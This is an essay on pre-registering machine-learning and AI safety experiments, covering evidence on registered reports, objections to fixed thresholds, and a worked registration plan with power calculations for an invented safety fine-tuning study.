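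Most machine-learning teams that register use plain pre-registration, without reviewers, and the evidence that this works is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* describes two earlier comparisons in psychology. In the first, 64 per cent of pre-registered studies had positive results, against 79 per cent of other studies, and the median effect size in the pre-registered studies was less than half as large. In the second, 48 per cent of pre-registered studies had positive results, against 66 per cent of the others. Both pre-registered groups included some registered reports. The paper also compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related ones and found no difference in positive results or effect sizes, though the pre-registered studies tended to have larger samples. Much of the apparent benefit of registered reports may therefore come from the review and the promise to publish.

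Plain registration also depends on someone comparing the plan with the paper. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, did this for 27 pre-registered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. They found deviations in 25, of which only one disclosed them all and nine disclosed none. Many of the deviations may have been harmless, but readers can't judge the undisclosed ones.

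In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared registered and unregistered papers in the parapsychology journal that Martin Johnson edited. The comparison covers 17 years and avoids differences between journals, but each study's researchers chose whether to register. Wiseman et al. call the evidence for a benefit "circumstantial".

In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports as much more rigorous than 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and their ratings showed no difference in novelty or creativity. The study tested the worry that reviewers who judge a plan without results might favour safe and dull research.

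### Cheap runs and many choices

Machine learning has too few registered studies for comparisons of this kind, so the argument there rests on incentives. Vaccaro makes this argument in a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper covers experiments in which language models replace human participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas.

A researcher can try hundreds of versions of an experiment on AI agents and publish one, because these experiments are cheap to repeat and easy to vary. Psychologists also have many choices to make, but each new version of an experiment takes time and money. Researchers who run standard benchmarks can repeat a test cheaply, but they have little freedom to change the questions or the metric.

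Such a search can even look like a robustness check. Vaccaro points out that someone could pick three models from her 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment and report a consistent human-like bias in all three. Most of the other versions would give a different result.

She therefore proposes a registration form on which researchers report how many prompts they tried in the pilot, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. To show that a result is robust, researchers list every prompt and model beforehand and report them all. They can also register how they will adapt the design, for instance by switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90 per cent. A team can register a set of prompts and a rule for combining the results, since any single prompt is, as critics say, an arbitrary choice among thousands.

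Machine-learning researchers already have another safeguard, releasing their code so that others can rerun it. Vaccaro argues that released code lets others reproduce the final version but does not show which versions the researchers discarded. Outsiders would have to search for those themselves, and few reviewers have the time.

Her simulation shows how far a researcher could steer a result but doesn't measure how often researchers do so. Her argument also applies only in part to experiments that train models, because training runs are too expensive for most teams to repeat casually. Once the models exist, however, trying another prompt, judge or checkpoint takes very little time or money. The hypothetical safety team could rescore its six models in dozens of ways in an afternoon, so it needs to register its evaluation choices at least as much as its number of seeds.

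### A registry and a venue for null results

The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposed a registry for safety research and a linked journal that would publish the results regardless of outcome. Teams could then avoid repeating one another's failures.

The post also lists reasons to doubt the plan. A failed experiment reveals little about an idea if the team was not competent, so qualified people would have to spend time on reviews. Some safety work would stay private. A registry might draw attention to dangerous research, and so could a conspicuous gap where such research was left out. Withholding a dangerous result from a registered experiment would also reveal something. The post concludes that the plan's drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits, and suggests small grants for writing up null results instead.

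Canale and Angdembay recorded their plans with general tools, which can date a plan but can't guarantee that the result will be published. A peer-reviewed alignment journal in preparation in 2026 planned to begin with foundational work and had no plans to accept replications at launch.

In a column for a magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Gundersen reported that none of the top 20 AI journals offered registered reports, although more than 250 journals across all fields did at the time. Eighteen of the 20 encouraged authors to share code and data. A likely reason for the lack of registered reports is that most AI researchers publish at annual conferences with a single deadline, which leaves no time to run an experiment between a review of the plan and a review of the results. A shortage of experiments can't be the reason, because his earlier survey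 classed 81 per cent of papers at top AI conferences as experimental.

### Objections to registering a plan

Safety researchers often discover behaviour that they didn't expect. Nobody could have registered a prediction of emergent misalignment before someone noticed it, and researchers who test only existing predictions would miss other unexpected behaviour. Vaccaro and Gundersen both accept that exploratory work has no hypothesis to register. Vaccaro wants researchers to label it as exploratory and register the follow-up. Betley and colleagues' 48 pre-registered questions gave a misalignment rate of 6 per cent instead of 20, which shows why the follow-up matters. If it requires new training runs that a team can't afford, the team can still publish its discovery without claiming to have confirmed it.

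A more damaging objection is that a team can secretly run the experiment, keep what works and then register it. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes it tempting to search for a result that works. A team that has to describe its pilots must lie to conceal such a search, she adds, but this requirement will not stop a team that is willing to lie.

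Data that could not have existed before registration offer better protection. If a useless remedy looked good in a secret rehearsal because of lucky seeds, that luck doesn't carry over to a registered test with new seeds. The team can prove the seeds are new by deriving them from a public random number released after registration. New seeds help less with a finished model at temperature 0, which gives nearly the same answers each time. In that case, a researcher can register the analysis and run it on the first suitable model that a developer releases afterwards.

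Neither remedy prevents a team from registering many plans privately and revealing only the one that succeeds. A team that tests 20 useless interventions at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Readers therefore need to know how many plans the team registered, including the ones it abandoned.

Many machine-learning teams date their plans only in their own repository, which they can alter. This objection is the easiest to meet, because an outside registry is free. A team that wants to keep its plan secret can instead publish a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. Even a reliable date shows only that the plan existed by then, and the team may already have had the data. A self-dated plan is still useful to readers who trust the team, because they can compare it with the paper.

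Registration can also preserve a bad design. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the weights of small neural networks, as text, to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it what each network had learned to do. For networks trained on four control tasks, Kundu padded every network to eight inputs and four outputs so that its shape would not reveal the task. But one of the tasks, LunarLander, has that shape, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A second version, with ten inputs and five outputs, happened to match another benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts.

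The registered grading rules had faults too. In a test where Claude had to draw the shape a network generates, an automatic judge could choose only between circle, square and triangle. It marked all 15 main drawings correct, including a "2" and a "3".

Kundu kept the rules unchanged, reported the results with an explanation of what was wrong, and registered the second version of the control-task experiment separately. The registration did not prevent the mistakes, but a silent correction would have visibly breached it. Reviewers or a trial on invented data might have caught the mistakes beforehand.

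Reynolds (2026) also kept to a doubtful answer key in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, which tests whether models can tell a command from text that quotes one. One item contains two conflicting colour instructions and tells the model to follow "the previous instruction". The answer fixed in advance was to ask which one. All three models picked a colour instead, but they did not all pick the same one, so the item may allow more than one reasonable reading. Reynolds kept the answer key and scheduled a review by people who would not see the models' answers. Meanwhile, he reports the models' success rate on pairs of prompts both with the disputed pair (12 of 24) and without it (12 of 21).

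### Objections to fixed thresholds

Other objections concern the pass mark or the statistical test, and a team can accept them and still register its plan. Reynolds did so with the second study in his project. He had fixed its numerical pass criteria before collecting any data. At least three of the four prompt sets he would write in each category had to show an effect whose whole 95 per cent interval lay above 0.20. The models also had to answer correctly at least 90 per cent of the time under each condition.

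He withdrew these gates before collecting data because estimates that pass a high threshold tend to be too large. If the safety team had 14 runs per arm and the true effect were four points, requiring the interval to lie above two points instead of zero would cut the pass rate from 80 to about 28 per cent and raise the average passing estimate from about 4.5 points to about 5.6.

Another part of the rule had the opposite fault because it subtracted the largest of several changes caused by irrelevant wording differences. The largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, as with the best of ten prompts, so the rule would have subtracted too much.

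Reynolds still treats 0.20 as the smallest effect worth acting on, but he now uses it to decide how many prompts to write. He plans to report one estimate that pools all the categories, with its uncertainty, and to base any decision on the stated consequences of being wrong. Reporting the estimate preserves the difference between an effect of 0.19 and an effect of zero, which would both have failed the gate but call for different next steps.

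The exaggeration misleads readers only if they see the passing estimates and not the others. A team can avoid this by reporting its estimate and interval whatever the verdict. Someone must also eventually decide whether to use the remedy, and without a threshold set in advance, the team can choose one after seeing the estimate. A registration can include both a rule for the verdict and a commitment to report the estimate. Vaccaro notes that registration doesn't require significance tests, because researchers can commit to an interval or a prediction error instead.

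In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) registered most of their experiments and used no significance tests. They built a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants investigate sabotage. The first part of the study uses no language model, and the same seed always produces the same history. When they added a rule for tracking what earlier evidence had shown, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts. They ran all 11 seeds they had declared. They argue that a significance test would assume a wider population of seeds for which they have no model.

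They are right if the claim is about those 11 histories, which they know completely. But repeating the same 11 exactly doesn't show whether the rule would help in a twelfth. Among the ten seeds new to the comparison, the rule reduced false accusations in five and made no difference in the other five. A two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives p of about 0.06, which is much weaker evidence than the fall from 44 to 4 appears to be.

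In the second part of the study, Marsden and colleagues used three runs per condition, including some with a live language model whose outputs are not exactly reproducible. They describe those runs individually and do not generalise from them. The safety team must generalise from its runs to recommend its remedy, because developers who adopt the remedy will train their own models with other seeds.

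## A complete registration, worked through

Suppose the safety team starts again and writes its plan first this time. Like the old experiment, the new one and all its scores are invented.

The team has a pool of several thousand safety examples. Each one pairs a request with an answer written for it, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it only sounds harmful. In both arms, the team fine-tunes the same base model on a developer's data mixed with 500 examples from the pool. In the treated arm, every request keeps its own answer. In the baseline arm, the team shuffles the answers among the requests, so the models train on the same kind of text but can't learn from it which requests to refuse. The team wants to know whether models trained on matched examples fulfil a smaller percentage of harmful requests than models trained on shuffled ones.

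Each run draws its own 500 examples, so that the result applies to the method, and each baseline run gets its own shuffle.

### Why six points

The smallest effect of interest depends on what the effect is worth. Writing a matched answer for every request costs money. Suppose the developer could spend the same money on reviewers who would stop six more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. Matching is then worth paying for only if it lowers the rate of harmful answers to these requests by at least six percentage points, so the team registers six points.

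Medical researchers often base this choice on what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale. A difference of nine millimetres matters because that is when patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

A pilot is a poor source for this number. *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff*, the protocol for a training trial, explains that pilots are usually too small to estimate an effect reliably, so researchers should decide on clinical grounds what effect is meaningful. They can still use the pilot's interval to check that an effect of that size is possible.

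Some teams have no cost or patient to base a margin on. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at five percentage points because the gaps between its two tiers of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of three and seven points. The safety team will likewise report what the verdict would have been at four and eight points, but only the verdict at six points counts.

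Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers without a practical or theoretical limit use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That limit reflects their resources, but it doesn't show that a smaller effect would be unimportant. With three seeds per arm and a spread of three points, the limit would be about nine points, and a team could dismiss a useful remedy with a smaller effect.

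The margin also has to be set before the data come in. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated each margin from its results, as the narrowest range that would contain the interval. Such a range always exists, so the paper calls its margins "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence. One margin was so wide that the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

### Six seeds or eleven

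The team trains five baseline models as a pilot. They fulfil 57, 60, 60, 64 and 64 per cent of the harmful requests, which gives a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of 3.0. For 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at 5 per cent, the usual formula gives

n = 15.7 × (3 / 6)² = 3.9 runs per arm

The small-sample correction raises the estimate by about one, to 4.9 seeds per arm, and the exact calculation gives slightly more than five. Six seeds per arm therefore seem to be enough.

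But a five-run pilot could easily have underestimated the spread. If the true value is 4.7 points, six seeds per arm give only about a 52 per cent chance of detecting a six-point effect. Knopov and Shvai recommend using an upper confidence limit on the spread, a remedy that also appears in Browne's *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination* (1995). In his simulations, using a limit at a given confidence level made the study large enough in at least that percentage of cases.

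Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, give the formula:

cautious variance = s² × k / χ²

Here s is the pilot's standard deviation and k is its degrees of freedom, which is one fewer than the number of runs if the pilot has a single arm. At the 80 per cent confidence level Browne recommends, χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls below 20 per cent of the time. For k = 4, χ² is 1.649.

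1. The cautious variance is 9 × 4 / 1.649, or 21.8.
2. Its square root, the cautious spread, is 4.67 points.
3. The formula gives 15.7 × (4.67 / 6)², or 9.5 runs per arm.
4. The small-sample correction raises this to 10.5, so the team needs 11 seeds per arm.

The number of seeds depends heavily on the confidence level. At 50 per cent, the plan still needs only six seeds, but *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* points out that a study planned this way has the intended power only half the time. The plan needs 16 seeds at 90 per cent and 24 at 95 per cent. Browne's 80 per cent is a compromise, and the team should state its chosen level in the registration.

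Whitehead and colleagues also show that a larger pilot can shrink the main study by enough to offset the pilot's extra size. The table applies their idea to this experiment, assuming that every pilot gives an estimate of three points.

| Pilot runs | Cautious spread (points) | Seeds per arm | Total runs, including the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 19 | 41 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 11 | 27 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 9 | 26 |
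| 10 | 3.9 | 8 | 26 |

A three-run pilot is a false economy here. Beyond five runs, the total hardly changes, so the team keeps its five.

### The acceptance rule

The team will subtract the treated mean from the baseline mean, so a positive gap is an improvement, and calculate Welch intervals for it. It checks the verdicts in this order:

1. If the whole 90 per cent interval lies below six points, the benefit is too small to matter.
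2. Otherwise, if the whole 95 per cent interval lies above zero, the claim is supported.
3. Any other result is inconclusive.

The first verdict comes from equivalence testing, which the team uses here to reject a benefit as large as the margin. The standard version uses two one-sided tests:

t₁ = (gap + 6) / standard error

t₂ = (gap − 6) / standard error

The team can reject a true gap of −6 or lower if t₁ is high enough, and a true gap of +6 or higher if t₂ is low enough. When both tests pass at the 5 per cent level, the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −6 and +6.

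The safety team needs only the second test. It won't pay for matched answers that make models more harmful, so its verdict doesn't need to separate "no effect" from "a harmful effect". Lakens calls this one-sided version a test for inferiority. Krishnamachari is stricter and wants the 95 per cent interval inside the margin, so a team has to state in its registration which interval applies.

The order of the checks matters because a gap can be significantly above zero and also reliably below six. Without a fixed order, the team could choose between "supported" and "too small to matter" after seeing the result.

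The team also writes the sentence it will publish for each verdict. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) did this for every experiment and barred anyone from lowering a threshold or adding seeds after seeing data.

The next table shows roughly how often each verdict would occur with 11 seeds per arm if the true spread is 4.7 points in both arms.

| True reduction | Too small to matter | Supported | Inconclusive | Measured gap of at least six |
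|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 2% | 8% | under 1% |
| 3 points | 42% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| 6 points | 5% | 81% | 14% | 50% |
| 8 points | under 1% | 97% | 3% | 84% |

If the true reduction is three points, any of the three verdicts could easily occur. With a smaller spread of three points, the result could not be inconclusive. That verdict is possible only if the half-widths of the 90 and 95 per cent intervals add up to at least six points, and at that spread they add up to about 4.9.

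### Requiring a measured gap of six

Under this rule, a measured gap of five points can support the claim that matched answers work better than shuffled ones, but the team needs six points to justify the cost. The team will therefore recommend paying for matched answers only if the claim is supported and the measured gap is at least six points.

This requirement reduces power, as the last column shows. If the true reduction is exactly six, the remedy passes only about half the time, however many seeds the team runs. The 0.8-point minimum in *TypedCSIP* has the same drawback.

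*Beyond p-values* (2019), which describes clinical trials with this kind of double requirement, argues that a 50 per cent chance is correct at that point. In the safety team's case, for example, if matching prevents exactly as many harmful answers as the reviewers would, the developer loses nothing with either choice, so a rule that passed the remedy 80 per cent of the time would favour it for no reason.

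The team should therefore plan for a true effect larger than six. With 11 seeds per arm and a spread of 4.67, the standard error of the gap is 4.67 × √(2/11), or 1.99 points. For an 80 per cent chance of measuring at least six, the true reduction must be

6 + 0.84 × 1.99 = 7.7 points

To have the same chance when the true reduction is only seven points, the team would need 31 seeds per arm. It decides that 11 are enough and states in the registration that it may fail to recommend a remedy that is only just worth using.

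An even stricter rule would require the whole 95 per cent interval to lie above six points. Passing it would be good evidence that the remedy is worth using, but with 11 seeds the true reduction would have to be about 12 points for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

### The remaining choices

**Seeds and order.** The treated runs use seeds 101 to 111 and the baseline runs use 201 to 211, with three reserve seeds for each arm. The arms don't share seeds because the pilot had no treated runs and so couldn't show whether pairing would help. The team trains all 22 models in random order. Krishnamachari warns against running one arm in the morning and the other in the afternoon, since a change in the equipment could then look like a treatment effect.

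**Crashed runs.** After a hardware or software fault, the team discards the run and restarts the same seed from the beginning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used a similar rule for two runs during which a computer went to sleep, and detected the sleep by comparing two clocks. After three crashes, the team uses the next reserve seed. A run that finishes always counts, however bad its score. The team reports the number of crashes in each arm, because a treatment that makes training crash is harder to use.

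**Exclusions.** The team drops no models. It drops a request, for all 22 models, only if the judge fails to label an answer to it after three attempts. If more than 2 per cent of answers in either arm reach the length limit, the team will raise the limit and regenerate every model's answers before the judge sees any of them. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) shows why this rule is needed. It compared models from two companies at writing tests that catch planted bugs. An early analysis gave p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ for a difference between them, but nearly all of that difference came from a limit that had silently cut off the wordier model's replies.

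**Software versions.** The registration lists the exact versions of the base model and the judge, along with the prompts and the temperature. On Vaccaro's form, researchers also give the date they accessed any model hosted on a company's servers, since the company may change the model without renaming it.

The verdict depends only on the percentage of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests that the models fulfil at the final checkpoint. The team also reports how often the models refuse harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the main outcome. If success on either of two outcomes counted as support, the team would have to test each at the 2.5 per cent level, which would take about 13 seeds per arm.

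**Planned looks.** There are none, so nobody compares the arms until all 22 models have scores. This can be hard in a long study. Fischetti read his main result at three seeds before increasing the number to eight, and he read further results while drafting the paper, with 106 of 144 runs finished. He disclosed both looks and kept the analysis unchanged.

If the baseline runs vary by more than the planned 4.7 points, the team applies the rule as written and adds no seeds. The intervals widen automatically, so the main drawback is a higher chance of an inconclusive verdict. Fischetti instead registered a maximum spread, above which he would call the whole study inconclusive. That prevents a noisy study from being reported as negative, but it could also discard an effect large enough to detect despite the noise.

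### Three results and their verdicts

Here are three ways the experiment could turn out, with 11 runs in each arm.

| | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline mean (standard deviation) | 62.0 (3.8) | 61.5 (2.8) | 61.0 (5.6) |
| Treated mean (standard deviation) | 53.5 (4.4) | 58.5 (3.0) | 57.0 (6.1) |
| Gap | 8.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% interval | 5.5 to 11.5 | 0.9 to 5.1 | −0.3 to 8.3 |
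| 95% interval | 4.8 to 12.2 | 0.4 to 5.6 | −1.2 to 9.2 |
| Verdict | Supported | Too small to matter | Inconclusive |

For result A, the standard error is √(3.8²/11 + 4.4²/11), or 1.75 points. Welch's formula gives 19.6 degrees of freedom, so the critical values of t are 1.73 for the 90 per cent interval and 2.09 for the 95 per cent interval. The measured gap is 8.5 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 5.5 to 11.5 and a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 12.2. The claim is supported because the 95 per cent interval lies above zero, and the benefit may be large enough to matter because the 90 per cent interval extends above six. The measured gap also exceeds six, so the team recommends paying for matched answers. It must also report that the true reduction could be as low as 4.8 points, which would not cover the cost.

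The gap in result B is statistically significant (p of about 0.025), so a team that had registered only a significance test would have announced a success. But the whole 90 per cent interval lies below the six-point margin. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study that used the same pair of tests, describes such effects as "too small to care about". The same data would have supported the claim if the team had chosen a margin of four points, which readers can see because the team reports the result for both margins.

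Result C has a larger gap than result B but is inconclusive. The baseline spread of 5.6 points exceeds the planned 4.7, and the interval includes both a slight increase in harm and a reduction of nine points. The team can't add a few more seeds and test again, but it can use these 22 runs as the pilot for a new registration. They give a cautious estimate of 6.9 points for the spread, and the new plan needs 22 new seeds per arm.

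### With only three seeds per arm

Another team has the same question but can do only six runs and no pilot. It can register the same interval for a verdict of "supported", because the t-test already allows for the small number of runs. If the spread turns out to be three points, the gap must exceed 6.8 points to pass. If the spread is 4.7 points, the gap must exceed 10.6. If the true reduction is six points, the chance of passing is about 45 per cent in the first case and 23 per cent in the second.

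Six runs can't show whether the scores are normally distributed, so the team also requires every treated model to do better than every baseline model. It drops the verdict "too small to matter", since three scores could be similar by luck and produce a narrow interval. Any result that doesn't meet both requirements for support is inconclusive.

*Two Routes to the Middle* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of training image models, is more cautious and makes no significance claims for comparisons with three seeds. Instead, the researchers registered 0.42 percentage points as an upper bound on the difference that seeds alone could produce, and used it only to judge whether a gap looked large. The paper also labels which results come from registered tests, which are descriptive and which are exploratory.

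The small team may claim:

- the measured gap, with its interval and all six scores
- a large effect, if the result meets both requirements
- that the method can produce a model with a certain score, if one did

The paper must label as exploratory any finding about particular kinds of request, other benchmarks or earlier checkpoints. It can't claim that the method works reliably, has no effect or leaves refusals of harmless requests unchanged.

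The six runs can also serve as a pilot for a larger study, pooling both arms to estimate the spread. Several small teams could agree on one plan in advance and combine their results. Lakens notes that ruling out small effects usually takes a meta-analysis, a joint analysis of several studies. Four teams with three seeds per arm would have 12 runs per arm, although differences between their set-ups would add some variation.

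### The registration form

The questions below broadly follow the AsPredicted form that van Miltenburg and colleagues describe. The first question on that form is whether researchers have already collected any data. The last row includes the time of the first result because *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) published such a record for each of its rules. One rule preceded its first result by a minute. According to the paper, the record "establishes order, not independence", because the researchers kept it in their own repository.

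| To fill in | The safety team's entry |
|---|---|
| Data that already exist: ___ | Five baseline pilot runs, kept out of the test |
| Claim: training on ___ changes ___ more than training on ___ does | Matched safety examples lower the harmful-answer rate more than shuffled ones do |
| Primary outcome, test set, checkpoint and judge: ___ | Percentage of 440 SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled, final checkpoint, named judge version |
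| Model versions, prompts and settings: ___ | Attached file |
| Smallest effect of interest: ___ because ___ | Six points, because reviewers at the same cost would stop as many harmful answers |
| Spread in the pilot: ___ and cautious value: ___ | 3.0 points; 4.7 points at 80% confidence |
| Runs per arm, seeds, reserves and order: ___ | 11; seeds 101–111 and 201–211; three reserves per arm; random order |
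| Too small to matter if: ___ | The 90% Welch interval lies wholly below six points |
| Otherwise supported if: ___ | The 95% Welch interval lies wholly above zero |
| Inconclusive if: ___ | Any other result |
| Recommended for use if: ___ | Supported, with a measured gap of at least six points |
| True effect needed for 80% power: ___ | Six points for "supported"; 7.7 for a recommendation |
| Crashed runs: ___ | Restart the same seed; use a reserve after three crashes; keep every finished run |
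| Exclusions and cut-off answers: ___ | Drop a request for all models or none; regenerate all answers if over 2% in either arm reach the limit |
| Looks before the end: ___ | None |
| If the spread exceeds the plan: ___ | Apply the same rule and add no seeds |
| Secondary outcomes: ___ | Refusals of harmless requests, reported whatever they show |
| Exploratory analyses: ___ | Kinds of request, other benchmarks and earlier checkpoints |
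| Place and time of registration: ___ and time of first result: ___ | Outside registry; first result added when it exists |
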